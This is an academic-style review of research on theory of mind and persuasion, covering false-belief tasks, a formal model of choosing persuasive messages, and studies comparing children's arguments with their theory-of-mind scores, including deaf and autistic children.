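# Theory of mind and persuasion: evidence from children and adults, and its use in persuasive AI

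## What theory of mind is and how it could help a persuader

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and emotions to others and to use these attributions to explain, predict or change what they do. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in a 1978 paper about chimpanzees (Leslie, 1994). Developmental psychologists soon applied the concept to children, and computer scientists have recently applied it to language models.

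*Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old* (Barajas, Linero and Alarcón, 2022) defines persuasion as using spoken or written language to change other people's minds so that they do something or refrain from doing it. Theory of mind would presumably help, since it is easier to change someone's mind if you know what they think. Psychologists have looked for this benefit in children and adults for more than twenty years, and AI researchers who build persuasive language models now cite the studies of children. It is hard to establish how much a persuader gains, partly because "theory of mind" covers several abilities and "persuasion" covers several outcomes.

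### The false-belief task

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, gave it to autistic children, children with Down's syndrome and typically developing children, using two dolls called Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble.

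The right answer is the basket. To give it, the child has to ignore where the marble really is and answer from what Sally believes. Psychologists chose a false belief for the test because, if Sally's belief were true, a child with no notion of beliefs could still answer correctly by reporting where the marble is.

Children who fail are rarely guessing, since they say quite consistently that Sally will look in the box. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, gathered 178 studies of the task and traced how the answers change with age. At two and a half, children were wrong more than 80% of the time. They stayed below chance until about 41 months, reached 50% at 44 months, and did reliably better than chance from their fourth birthday. By 56 months, about 75% of answers were correct. It made no difference whether the character was a doll, a drawing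 or a real person, or whether the experimenter asked where the character would look or what the character would think. Presenting the switch as a trick on the character nearly doubled the odds of a right answer, but it helped equally at every age. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's understanding really changes in these years, and that the early errors do not come merely from confusing tests.

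A test that most five-year-olds pass cannot distinguish a persuasive ten-year-old from an unpersuasive one, let alone rank adults, so researchers who study older children and adults need harder tests.

In the basic task, the child reasons about what Sally believes, which psychologists call first-order theory of mind. The usual next step is second-order theory of mind, which is reasoning about what one person believes about another's beliefs. In the second-order version of the task, Sally peeks back into the room and sees Anne move the marble, but Anne doesn't notice. The child is asked where Anne thinks Sally will look. The correct answer is the basket, because Anne doesn't know that Sally saw. Barajas and colleagues put the usual age for this reasoning at six or seven. Younger children tend to answer "in the box", an error that is hard to interpret because the box is both where the marble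 is and where Sally will look. *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, a computational modelling study, traces the mistake to children applying first-order reasoning to a second-order question. Adults do this kind of reasoning whenever they wonder what a salesman wants them to think.

All of this concerns cognitive theory of mind, which is reasoning about what people know and believe. Affective theory of mind is reasoning about what they feel. In one of the tasks Barajas and colleagues use to test it, a medicine box really holds sweets, and the child has to say how a character will feel on receiving it unopened. The correct answer is sad, because the character expects medicine. In another, a boy whose classmates have mocked him hides his sadness so that they will stop, and the child has to say how he tries to look and why. The harder kinds of affective reasoning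 develop later than their cognitive counterparts. *Non-linearities in Theory-of-Mind Development* (Blijd-Hoogewys and van Geert, 2017) reports how 324 Dutch children aged 3 to 11 scored on illustrated stories about emotions, desires and beliefs. Scores kept rising until about the age of ten. So a child can pass the Sally-Anne task at four and still have years of development left, much of it in the abilities that a persuader might want most.

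### From predicting people to changing them

Nearly all these tasks ask for a prediction or an explanation. In *Planning with Theory of Mind*, Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) argue that this misses a large part of what the ability is for. They compare it to assuming that people learn about cooking to predict what a kitchen will serve, rather than to cook.

Their running example has a man called Harold, who wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw the truck in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict that he will walk north. She might reason that seeing the truck gave Harold a belief about where it is, and that this belief and his desire for lunch will lead him to form a plan. Or she might have noticed over many lunches that Harold goes wherever he last saw the truck. Her prediction is right either way. Moore, Cooper and colleagues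 (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, argue that the test with Sally's marble has the same problem, because the rule that people look for things where they left them is enough to pass it without thinking about beliefs.

Now suppose Grace wants Harold to find the truck, and Harold uses the south door of the building only on days when the truck is in the south lot. His use of the door then predicts very well where he will eat. But if Grace urges him to take the south door, he will go out through it and turn north, still believing what he believed before. If she tells him to look out of the south window, he will see the truck. To know which suggestion will work, Grace needs to know what causes Harold's behaviour, and she can't learn that from a record of what correlates with it.

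Ho and colleagues then make her task harder. Grace wants to send Harold south without letting their officemate Luke know about the truck, so she announces that there are free T-shirts in the south lot. Both men believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so only Harold goes. Grace could not have learned this trick by watching past lunches, because it has never happened before. Her announcement is a well-meant lie, and it draws on the same skill as her honest advice about the window.

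Moore and colleagues name these three abilities. Associative theory of mind is the learned link between cues and behaviour, as when Grace predicts from habit where Harold will walk. Causal theory of mind is understanding how beliefs and desires produce behaviour. Planning theory of mind is using that understanding in a live exchange to choose what to ask or say.

People can also influence others without planning. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, and she likes his smile, she may start using the phrase more often without asking why it works. Ho and colleagues call this habit and compare it to the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, in which a learner repeats whatever has brought a reward and builds no model of why. They suspect that much everyday influence is habitual, and that people plan mostly when the goal is new or their usual approach is blocked. This is a hypothesis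 from a theoretical review. They list as an open question how an observer can tell whether someone planned or acted from habit, and this difficulty recurs in almost every study of persuasion.

### Four steps and a formula

A persuader's planning has four steps. The persuader first finds out what the recipient believes and wants. Next, they predict how each possible message would change those beliefs and desires, and what the recipient would then do. They choose a message, and after the reply they revise their view of the recipient and repeat the steps. Moore and colleagues describe much the same sequence as inquiring, simulating and intervening.

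Ho and colleagues define planning as the choice of the action with the highest expected value. If all that the persuader values is a yes, the rule becomes:

best message = the *m* that maximises Σₛ P(*s* | *e*) × P(accept | *m*, *s*)

Here *m* is a message, *s* is one possible state of the recipient's mind (some combination of beliefs and desires), and *e* is the persuader's evidence so far. P(*s* | *e*) is how likely the persuader thinks that state is, and P(accept | *m*, *s*) is the chance that a recipient in that state would accept the message. For each message, the persuader multiplies these two probabilities for every state and adds up the results, then chooses the message with the highest total. Real persuaders usually care about more than acceptance (Grace cared about Luke), so the sum must also include the value of each outcome.

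A boy will not stroke a cat because he thinks either that it bites or that it is dirty, and the persuader does not know which. The persuader can tell him "it is gentle" or "it is clean". Psychologists have given children similar tasks, but the numbers in this example are invented. If the reply that fits the boy's worry works 90% of the time and the other works 10% of the time, a persuader who is 80% sure that he fears a bite has a 74% chance of success with "it is gentle" (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1).

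| What the persuader does | If 80% sure he fears a bite | If 50% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Says "it is gentle" | 74% | 50% |
| Says "it is clean" | 26% | 50% |
| Asks him why, then gives the fitting reply | 90% | 90% |

Asking raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points for a persuader who had no idea of the answer, by 16 for one who was fairly sure, and not at all for one who was already certain. This assumes that the boy answers truthfully and that asking has no downside. Those assumptions are reasonable in the example of the boy and the cat, but much less so for a buyer who suspects that the seller will use her answer against her.

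The last step is to revise the estimate after the reply. Suppose the persuader is 80% sure the boy fears a bite and says "it is gentle", but the boy still refuses. This refusal is much more likely if he was worried about dirt, so by Bayes' rule the probability that he fears a bite falls from 80% to about 31%. The persuader should switch to "it is clean", which now has about a 65% chance of working.

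Whatever the boy is worried about, one of the two replies fits and the other does not. On the same numbers, if the replies work independently, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. A persuader who knows nothing about him and gives both replies therefore succeeds 91% of the time, slightly more often than one who asks first and gives only the reply that fits (90%). This assumes that the boy stays to listen and that "it is clean" does not give him the idea that cats are dirty. Where talking takes little effort and a wrong argument does no harm, giving every argument can replace knowing the recipient. Theory of mind should help most when there is time for only one argument, or when the wrong one backfires.

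### Persuasion that would work on almost anyone

According to the main rival account of why persuasion succeeds, the persuader does not need to know what a particular recipient thinks, because some messages work on nearly everybody. These messages may contain a fact the recipient had not heard, sound fluent and confident, or use a rhetorical device that has worked since antiquity. Moore and colleagues list memorised arguments, classical rhetoric and novel facts as ways a language model might persuade without tracking anyone's mental state.

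In the formula, this means P(accept | *m*, *s*) is about the same for every *s*, so the persuader's beliefs about the recipient drop out of the sum. Suppose the boy's sister strokes the purring cat in front of him, and this works 85% of the time whatever his worry was. That beats the best guess of the persuader who was 80% sure, and asking him about his worry first would add only five percentage points.

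Success at persuasion alone is poor evidence of theory of mind, because someone who changes many minds may understand what those people think or may just have good material. An experimenter can tell which only by varying what the persuader knows about the recipient and checking whether the success rate changes, or by using a recipient on whom rhetoric has no effect, and most studies of persuasion do neither.

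The two accounts are less opposed than they sound. An advertisement may work on most people because its writer understood what most people fear. The writer used theory of mind, but applied it once to an average person instead of separately to each individual. Habits also often begin as plans, as Ho and colleagues point out. A salesman may have developed his routine pitch through years of close attention to customers, even if he now delivers it without paying them much attention. All this is compatible with the rival account, on which a persuader gains little from modelling the particular recipient in the moment. The case for adding a theory-of-mind component to a persuasive AI system depends on that gain being larger.

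The biologists Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, also linked mind-reading with manipulation, but as the roles of two different animals. Beecher (2021), in *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, explains that their manipulator is the sender of a signal, which gains by altering the behaviour of others, while their mind-reader is the receiver, which gains by anticipating what the sender will do. Their earlier paper, from 1978, had concentrated on the sender and treated the receiver as more or less passive. In the 1984 version, the receiver could resist manipulation, which Beecher calls "sales resistance".

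Krebs and Dawkins write that mind-reading "is not a necessary prerequisite for the evolution of manipulation", though it often comes first. The mind-reading they mean is the victim's. An animal that takes bared teeth for the start of an attack will back away from bared teeth alone, so a bluffer can exploit its skill at reading others. The same is true of people, up to a point. A shopper who judges character by a steady gaze can be misled by a salesman who has practised one.

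Krebs and Dawkins's argument carries over to human persuasion only in part. They were explaining how signals evolve over generations, and by mind-reading they meant anticipating behaviour, which needs only associative theory of mind. Their argument therefore cannot establish whether understanding a listener helps a human persuader. But it does take account of the recipient's interests, which the four steps leave out. Where interests conflict, they expected an arms race in which signals take ever more effort and receivers grow ever more sceptical. Where interests coincide, they expected quiet signals that take little effort, which they called "conspiratorial whispers". Noble (1998), in *Co-operative and competitive signalling*, modelled part of this as a simple game in which one animal knows, say, whether there is food nearby and another decides whether to respond to its call. Honest signalling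 was stable only when both sides gained on balance. When their interests conflicted, the analysis found no stable communication, because one side or the other did better by opting out. A recipient who suspects such a conflict will discount even a message that fits her beliefs perfectly, so *s* should include what she thinks of the persuader as well as what she thinks of the cat.

### What studies count as success

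The formula treats acceptance as a plain fact, but studies of persuasion measure at least four different things: the variety of a persuader's arguments, the quality of those arguments, compliance (whether the recipient does what the persuader wanted) and attitude change (whether the recipient comes to think differently). A result about one may not hold for the others.

Research on children relies heavily on measures of variety and quality. In the task that Barajas and colleagues used, for example, the child imagines a friend's birthday party with one slice of cake left. Everyone was supposed to have one slice, and the child has already eaten one. The child has to say what they would tell the friend's mother to get the last slice. An experimenter playing the mother asks for another argument, up to three in all. Variety is the number of different arguments the child gives, from zero to three.

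Scorers rate quality by the child's best argument. A bare request or a "please" gets half a point. A real argument gets one point if it is about the child's own needs, or two if it is about the mother or somebody else. It gets one more point if it depends on something material, or two more if it depends on something mental. "My mother is not going to serve dinner for me" therefore earns two points, and warning the mother that an uneaten slice will end up in the bin earns three.

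Children score higher under this scheme when they consider the other person's point of view, which is close to what a theory-of-mind test measures. Barajas and colleagues acknowledge that indicators of persuasive ability are often measures of the ability to consider mental states. A correlation between the two scores could therefore come partly from this overlap. The task also doesn't test whether an argument would win the child the cake, because the experimenter asks for another argument whatever the child says. "I am very hungry" is scored as self-centred, for example, though it might persuade a friend's mother in real life.

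Measuring compliance avoids that problem because the recipient, rather than the scorer, decides whether to buy the product, donate, or pick the option the persuader was pushing. But people may comply for reasons that have little to do with the argument, such as politeness, tiredness with the conversation, or fondness for the person asking. All three may influence an adult whom a child is trying to persuade in an experiment.

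Research on persuasion by language models usually measures attitude change. Participants rate how far they agree with a claim, talk with the model, and rate the claim again. The difference between the ratings is the agreement shift. This measure is closer than compliance to the change of mind in the definition of persuasion. However, it is self-reported, often minutes after the conversation, and a change in attitude need not lead to action, since the boy may fully agree that the cat is gentle and still not touch it.

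## Children's arguments compared with their theory-of-mind scores

Psychologists studied how children persuade before anyone had coined the term "theory of mind". In 1976, Ruth Clark and Jesse Delia asked schoolchildren how they would persuade their mother or a woman they did not know. They were looking for "listener-adapted communication", meaning appeals shaped to the listener. Kołodziejczyk (2012), in *Korzystanie z informacji o przekonaniach w tworzeniu argumentu perswazyjnego*, summarises the stages they described: children begin to respond to the other person's objections between about nine and eleven, and begin to point out what that person stands to gain only after twelve. Robert Selman, who studied how children negotiate, did not think they took account of the other side's point of view before the age of eight.

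These ages are surprisingly late, given that most children pass the false-belief task before age five. Perhaps children understand beliefs for years before they can use that understanding in an argument. Or they may have struggled with the early tasks because they lacked the words or ideas to compose a whole appeal. From 2000 onwards, the psychologist Karen Bartsch and her colleagues gave children tasks that required little composing.

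### Choosing the reply that fits

The earlier example of the boy and the cat comes from one of these tasks. *Habilidades de persuasión en niños y niñas de 6 a 12 años* (Barajas, Linero and Cedeño, 2019) describes the original task, in which a character called Juan refuses to brush a cat, saying either that cats bite or that they are dirty. The child passes by choosing the reply that contradicts his belief ("gentle" or "clean"). Juan states his belief, so the child only has to use it, without working it out first.

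In 2000, Bartsch and London had children aged 4 to 12 choose the argument that would best help a character persuade a parent to buy a pet or a toy. Bartsch, London and Campbell used stories and puppets in a 2007 follow-up with children aged 3 to 7. Kołodziejczyk interprets the whole series as showing that, from about age six, children gradually begin to fit their arguments to the recipient's beliefs.

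Researchers disagree about whether false-belief scores predicted success in the 2007 study. Barajas and colleagues (2022) list it among the studies that found a relation. Kołodziejczyk writes that it found none, and that many children who passed the false-belief test still chose an argument that ignored the recipient's doubt. Her account is more specific. If she is right, knowing that people can hold false beliefs is not enough to make a child argue against those beliefs.

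Kołodziejczyk then tested the link herself, in two studies with 253 Polish children aged 4 to 8. In one of her stories, a girl called Basia wants a puppy. Her father thinks it might ruin the furniture when everyone is out, and her mother thinks it will make too much noise. The child decides what Basia should say to each parent, and gets a point for any reply that addresses that parent's concern. The child has to think of a reply for some questions and choose between two replies for others.

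Children did much better when they chose a reply than when they had to compose one. In the second study, which used both kinds of question in every story, four-year-olds averaged 5.9 points out of 8 when they chose, where guessing would have given them 4. They averaged only 1.6 out of 8 when they had to think of the reply themselves. Six-year-olds averaged 7.6 for choosing and 4.6 for composing. So the early researchers' tasks probably hid some of what younger children could do, although even six-year-olds often failed to answer an objection they had just heard.

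Kołodziejczyk compared the children's persuasion scores with their false-belief scores, holding age constant. In the first study, with 165 children aged 4 to 8, first-order false-belief understanding correlated with the persuasion score at 0.32, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise together perfectly. It accounted for 8% of the variation in persuasion beyond what age explained, or 11% when she gave credit for correct false-belief answers without an explanation. Second-order understanding did not reliably explain any more of the variation. In the second study, with 88 children aged 4 to 6 and a wider set of tests, first- and second-order understanding together accounted for 23% of the variation beyond what age explained, or 18% under the more lenient scoring.

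The larger figures need some caution. Under the lenient scoring, five- and six-year-olds averaged 2.96 out of 3 on the first-order questions, so that part of the correlation depends almost entirely on differences among the 30 four-year-olds.

Children could also choose the right reply without thinking about beliefs. In one question, they choose whether Basia should tell her father that the puppy certainly won't ruin the furniture, or that it is very well behaved. A child who noticed that he had just mentioned furniture could pick the reply containing that word, which requires only associative theory of mind. The other reply is also a sensible thing to say to a father worried about his furniture, but it scores nothing because it repeats Basia's own opinion of the puppy.

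Sato and Wakebe tested 120 children aged 4 and 5 with stories in which the person to be persuaded held more than one belief. In one story, a boy wants a bird. His mother thinks a bird would be clean but noisy, and she refuses, so the boy should offer her a quiet bird. Children found this harder than the version in which the mother had only one belief, and they gave a suitable reply only when they could identify the belief behind her refusal. Identifying the belief that causes a refusal is closer to causal theory of mind than anything in the simpler stories. Because the questions about the mother's belief and the boy's reply concern the same story, the result is better evidence of how a child arrives at a reply than a correlation between two separate tests, although a child who follows stories well would still do better on both questions.

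### Making up arguments

In *I can talk you into it*, Slaughter, Peterson and Moore (2013) asked children aged 3 to 8 to persuade a puppet to eat broccoli or brush its teeth. The puppet justified its refusal with up to three beliefs. Children got one point for each different argument beyond ordering or begging, such as a threat, an incentive, a demonstration or a new way of looking at the matter, and half a point for a bare "please". Children with higher false-belief scores produced more arguments.

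This held for positive arguments, such as the offer of a treat, but not for negative ones, such as warnings about rotten teeth or lost privileges. Barajas, Linero and Cedeño suggest that negative persuasion requires less theory of mind because it often amounts to a warning or threat aimed at changing what the puppet wants. That fits the rival account, in which some messages persuade nearly everyone. Almost everyone dislikes being punished, so a child can make a threat while knowing very little about the listener.

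A simpler explanation is that the children may have used too few negative arguments for a correlation to show up. When Barajas and colleagues asked 103 children aged 6 to 12 how they would get a little brother to eat his vegetables, the best argument was positive for 83.5% of them and negative for only 15.5%.

The same 103 children also did the task with the last slice of cake. They gave more arguments when the benefit was the brother's than when it was their own. Over 70% gave at least two arguments for eating vegetables, while 57% gave only one for getting the cake. Their theory-of-mind scores were only weakly related to their arguments. For example, children who were better at explaining the feelings involved in a social blunder gave more varied arguments to the brother, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.26. The team had about eleven theory-of-mind scores, three measures of argument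 and two tasks, so there were about sixty-six possible correlations. About three of those would be statistically significant at the usual threshold by chance, and the team describes five that were. Vocabulary had a correlation of 0.31 with the quality of the arguments for cake, which is higher than any correlation the team describes between a theory-of-mind score and a measure of argument.

To and colleagues (2016) studied Chinese schoolchildren, some of them autistic. According to Barajas and colleagues, the children, aged 6 to 12, had to persuade their mother to buy a cat and the experimenter to lend them a phone or music player. The researchers ranked the arguments on four levels, with appeals to the other person's interests or benefit at the top. Children with the highest theory-of-mind scores used higher-level arguments.

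*Theory of mind, affective empathy, and persuasive strategies in school‐aged children* (Lonigro, Baiocco and colleagues, 2017) reports a study of 142 primary-school children in Italy. The children took a harder theory-of-mind test, in which they had to explain why characters in stories said what they did. The researchers sorted the children's arguments into self-oriented ones, about the child's own needs, and "hetero-oriented" ones, about the other person. Children with higher scores used more hetero-oriented arguments and fewer self-oriented ones. Theory of mind still predicted which kind they used after the researchers allowed for gender, age and verbal ability. Affective empathy, which means sharing other people's feelings rather than working out what they are, made little difference.

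Kołodziejczyk and Bosacki (2017), in *Young-School-Aged Children’s Use of Direct and Indirect Persuasion*, tested 95 children aged 5 to 7 on their understanding of other people's intentions. Those who understood intentions better suggested more ways to persuade a parent or a friend, regardless of their age or how well they expressed themselves.

Children seem to use these skills less when nobody is testing them. In 2010, Bartsch, Wright and Estes analysed recorded conversations between four young children and their parents. According to Kołodziejczyk (2016), in *Relacyjna specyfika perswazji w dziecięcych zabawach w przekonywanie*, the children talked readily about their own feelings and desires but seldom changed their approach in response to signs of what the parent was thinking. Only two of the four sometimes moved from begging to something more advanced, such as explaining. Four children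 are too few to generalise from, but the finding is a useful check on tasks in which an adult asks the child to be persuasive.

### The last slice of cake

In 2022, Barajas and colleagues used the cake task again with 143 children aged 6 to 12 from three schools in one district. They gave each child separate overall scores for cognitive and affective theory of mind, which they believed no earlier study of persuasion had done.

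The cognitive score combined the second-order version of the Sally-Anne task with questions about faux pas. In the faux pas stories, someone says something hurtful because they don't know a relevant fact, for instance that the girl they are talking about is in the toilet and can hear them. The child has to explain why the speaker should not have said it. The affective score came from the two tasks described earlier, about the sweets in the medicine box and the mocked boy who hides his sadness.

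Affective theory of mind correlated with the total persuasion score at 0.32. The correlations for cognitive theory of mind (0.08) and age (0.05) were not distinguishable from zero. When the researchers put all three into one regression, only affective theory of mind predicted the total. The same was true when they analysed variety, overall quality and the two components of quality separately. Both affective tasks contributed.

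A correlation of 0.32 means that the two scores share about 10% of their variation, because the shared proportion is the square of the correlation. The paper also states that each extra point of affective theory of mind went with 0.88 extra points of persuasion, but this figure cannot be right. The persuasion total is the sum of the variety and quality scores, which had slopes of 0.175 and 0.282, so the slope for the total should be about 0.46.

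Barajas and colleagues suggest that reasoning about beliefs didn't matter because nearly all children of this age have enough cognitive theory of mind to persuade. The remaining differences in persuasion would then depend on reasoning about feelings. Their figures don't support this very well, because the average cognitive score was 2.29 out of 7 and no child scored above 5, which leaves plenty of room for differences between children.

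Lonigro and colleagues had found the reverse. According to Barajas and colleagues, children's arguments in that study were related to their scores on stories about what characters thought, but not on stories about emotions. The two studies had almost the same number of children, overlapping ages and a task in which the child wanted something for themselves. Barajas and colleagues point out that the Italian test conveyed mental states through language, while their own affective tasks used facts, such as what was in a box. This difference may explain the conflicting results, but neither study tested it. For now, the claim that affective theory of mind is the part that matters for persuasion depends mainly on one research group's results from one task involving a cake.

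It is also odd that persuasion scores did not rise with age. Clark and Delia saw large changes between 6 and 12, and in Kołodziejczyk's studies even a year or two made a difference among younger children. Barajas and colleagues conclude that a child's persuasive ability depends more on theory of mind than on age. Alternatively, their scoring may miss much of what makes twelve-year-olds more persuasive than six-year-olds.

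### Points for mentioning the other person's mind

The main weakness of these studies is in their scoring. Here are three replies to the friend's mother, with the points each earns for quality.

| Reply | Whom it is about | What it is about | Quality points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am very hungry" | The child (1) | Something material (1) | 2 |
| "It is the cake that I like the most" | The child (1) | Something mental (2) | 3 |
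| "You are an excellent cook" | The mother (2) | Something mental (2) | 4 |

The compliment earns twice as many points as the appeal to hunger because it is about the mother and gives her something to feel pleased about. If both replies worked exactly half the time with real mothers, paying attention to the mother's mind would make no difference to who gets the cake. The correlation would still be 0.32, because none of the numbers used to calculate it depend on what a mother would do.

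The positive correlation depends on the researchers' assumption that arguments about the recipient are better. A different scoring scheme could reverse it. For example, a scorer could reasonably consider a sincere personal need the most moving thing a child can mention, and give it the most points. The Italian children with higher theory-of-mind scores would then have come out as the worse persuaders, because they used fewer self-oriented arguments.

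Theory-of-mind scores also depend partly on whether children mention what people think. In the task with the medicine box, a child who says that the character will be sad "because no one likes medicines" gets one point. A child who says that he will be sad because he will believe there are medicines inside gets three. Both children predict the right feeling, but only the second mentions the character's belief. A child who habitually talks about what people think and feel will therefore do well on both tests. Barajas and colleagues also adapted the cake task from a theory-of-mind test. In that test, a boy tells the school cook that he will get no dinner at home so that she will double his sausages, and the child being tested has to explain why the boy says this.

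Measures of persuasion and perspective-taking overlap most in Kołodziejczyk's 2016 study, where both came from the same sentences. In the study, 90 children aged 5 to 7 tried to persuade a puppet to play or go to the cinema. References to what both characters would think or feel, such as "we won't be bored", correlated at 0.43 with strategies such as compromise and bargaining, after she controlled for age and how much the child said. Some correlation was almost inevitable, because it is hard to propose a compromise without referring to both sides. Her count of all words for thoughts, feelings and wants was less closely tied to the definition of a good strategy, and it had almost no relation to how often children tried to persuade the puppet or answered its objections.

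Although the measures in these studies overlap, a correlation between them was not guaranteed. A child may understand other minds well and still say only "please", and the 2022 study found a negligible correlation for cognitive theory of mind. When a correlation does appear, it is some evidence that children who understand other people's feelings use that understanding without being told to. It does not show whether their arguments then work better.

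Most of these studies cannot show whether the children's arguments persuaded anyone, because the recipient either followed a script or was imaginary. Kołodziejczyk's puppet objected that it did not feel like it, that it held a belief that counted against the idea, that it expected to be bored, and that it was raining. After these four objections it agreed, whatever the child had said. In the cake task, the experimenter asked for another argument regardless of how good the last one was, and the stories about Juan and Basia had no live recipient. *Peer persuasion strategies during rule following in 4- to 6-year-olds* is an exception, because it records whether children complied with their partners.

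The number of different arguments is a fairer measure than their quality, because a child can score full marks for variety with three reasons that are all about themselves. This number still correlates with theory of mind. Slaughter and colleagues found a correlation with false-belief understanding, and Kołodziejczyk and Bosacki found one between the understanding of intentions and the number of proposals. In the 2022 cake study, the slope for variety implies a difference of about one argument between children with the lowest and highest possible affective scores, which is substantial given that the average child gave 1.27 arguments.

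Measuring variety only partly avoids the objection, however. Slaughter and colleagues gave no credit for orders or begging, so they too made some judgement about what counts as persuasion. More importantly, a persuader who had no idea what the recipient thought would also use a long list of arguments, like the one who tells the boy both that the cat is gentle and that it is clean. A child with many arguments may have understood the recipient's possible objections, or may just be inventive or talkative.

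### Age, language and self-control

Older children know more about minds and also argue better, so the two scores would rise together even if neither affected the other. The same goes for children with larger vocabularies, who can follow the stories in a false-belief test more easily and think of more things to say to a puppet. Among the studies that describe their controls, some account for age and vocabulary better than others.

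| Study | Children | Age held constant? | Language held constant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kołodziejczyk, 2012 | 253, aged 4 to 8 | Yes | No |
| Kołodziejczyk and Bosacki | 95, aged 5 to 7 | Yes | Yes, expressive language |
| Lonigro and colleagues | 142, aged 8 to 11 | Yes | Yes, verbal ability |
| Barajas and colleagues, 2019 | 103, aged 6 to 12 | No | No |
| Barajas and colleagues, 2022 | 143, aged 6 to 12 | Yes | No |

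Both Barajas studies included a vocabulary test. In 2019 the team reported how vocabulary correlated with persuasion but did not adjust the theory-of-mind results for it. In 2022 they used the test only to make sure all the children were developing typically. Such screening removes children with unusually poor language but leaves ordinary differences in language among the rest.

An adjustment could matter a good deal. In the 2019 study, the quality of children's arguments for cake correlated at 0.31 with vocabulary and at 0.19 with the ability to explain a hidden emotion. The study does not give the correlation between vocabulary and the hidden-emotion score, but suppose it was 0.4. The correlation that remains when vocabulary is held constant is then:

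(0.19 − 0.4 × 0.31) / √((1 − 0.4²)(1 − 0.31²)) ≈ 0.08

More than half of an already weak relation would disappear. If the two scores correlated at about 0.6, nothing would remain.

In her 2012 study, Kołodziejczyk did not measure language, but she argues that it cannot explain her whole result. She scored the false-belief tests twice, once giving credit for a good explanation and once only for the right answer. If verbal skill were behind the correlation, the correlation should mostly vanish when explanations no longer count. It generally weakened a little but remained. The check is sensible but limited, because a child still has to understand a fairly long story to give the right answer. Lonigro and colleagues and Kołodziejczyk and Bosacki provide better evidence, since both teams measured language directly and still found a relation.

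None of the five studies lists executive function among its controls. Executive function is the set of abilities people use to keep information in mind, hold back impulses and switch between ideas. In the false-belief task, a child has to hold back what they know about where the marble is. A child who wants cake has to hold back "but I want it" long enough to think of an argument that might appeal to the mother, then switch to another idea when she asks for more. Good executive function could therefore raise both scores independently of theory of mind.

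Four-year-olds often understand beliefs but rarely come up with an argument that addresses one. Kołodziejczyk suggests that they may lack the cognitive control to apply what they know, which would mean that executive function lets children put theory of mind to use. Alternatively, executive function might only make theory-of-mind and argument scores rise together. A study that tests each child once, without measuring executive function, cannot distinguish these explanations. It also cannot rule out that arguing with other people helps children learn what those people think.

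## Evidence of cause in children: delayed development, training and counted success

A ten-year-old may both argue well and do well on theory-of-mind tests because of age alone. To find out whether one ability produces the other, researchers need to study children whose theory of mind is unusual for their age, or teach it to some children and not others. They have tried both, but the teaching experiments have mostly been about lying.

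### Children whose theory of mind develops late

If children become persuasive by learning to understand minds, those who learn this late should also become persuasive late. If persuasion just comes with age, these late learners should persuade about as well as other children their age.

Deaf children with hearing parents are especially useful for this comparison. Many of them learn to sign late, and until then they have little chance to talk with anyone about what people think. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews the research on them. In an early study, Peterson and Siegal gave two versions of the Sally-Anne task to 26 deaf Australian children with an average age of ten and a half. Only 35% passed both. But the two children in the group with deaf, signing parents did well, so Peterson and Siegal compared children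 with different languages at home in another study.

| Group | Children | Average age | False-belief tasks passed, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf, hearing family, learned to sign late | 34 | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
| Autistic | 22 | 9 years 6 months | 1.59 |
| Moderate to severe hearing loss, grew up with speech | 14 | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Typically developing, hearing | 21 | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |
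| Deaf, with another deaf signer at home | 11 | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |

The deaf children who learned to sign late did worse at nine than hearing children did at four and a half. Deafness alone cannot explain this, because the deaf children with another signer at home scored highest on average of all the groups. The three groups with hearing loss did not differ reliably in age, non-verbal intelligence or verbal ability. Peterson and Siegal suggest that a child who shares a fluent language with someone at home can talk about things that nobody can point to, such as a mistaken belief.

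In *Nimble negotiators* (2018), Peterson, Slaughter and Wellman added persuasion to this kind of comparison. In two studies, they tested 167 typically developing, deaf or autistic children aged 3 to 12. The children took theory-of-mind tests and tried to persuade someone in unscripted conversations. In all the groups, older children used more high-level arguments, meaning ones rich in information.

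According to Barajas and colleagues, the variety of the children's arguments was also related to their theory of mind. When children aged 3 to 11 argued for something that would benefit the other person, those who better understood hidden emotions produced more varied arguments. When children aged 5 to 12 wanted something that would disadvantage the other person, the variety of their arguments was related to their understanding of both hidden emotions and sarcasm.

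Improvement with age does little to distinguish the two explanations. Children with delayed theory of mind also get better at understanding minds as they grow, so their arguments should improve whether the cause is theory of mind or something else that develops with age. The relation with theory-of-mind scores is more informative, because in a mixed sample a deaf ten-year-old may score below a hearing six-year-old. As a hypothetical example, suppose age and theory of mind correlate at 0.8 among typically developing children. Then only 36% of the variation in theory of mind is independent of age (1 − 0.8²). If adding delayed children lowers the correlation to 0.4, the share rises to 84%, which makes the effects of age and theory of mind much easier to separate.

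It also helps to study two groups whose delays have different causes. If only autistic children argued poorly, the reason might be something else about autism, such as less interest in winning people over. That explanation would not apply to deaf children who also argued poorly. Comparing deaf children who signed early with those who signed late would rule out hearing loss as the cause.

However, no such comparison can rule out the effects of missed conversation. A child who has missed years of talk about what people think has also missed years of asking for things, being refused and trying again. This could delay theory of mind and persuasion separately. Matching the groups on verbal ability helps only a little. Peterson and Siegal, for instance, relied on teachers' ratings of vocabulary, comprehension and expression on five-point scales, and a child could be rated well without ever having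 had to persuade a parent.

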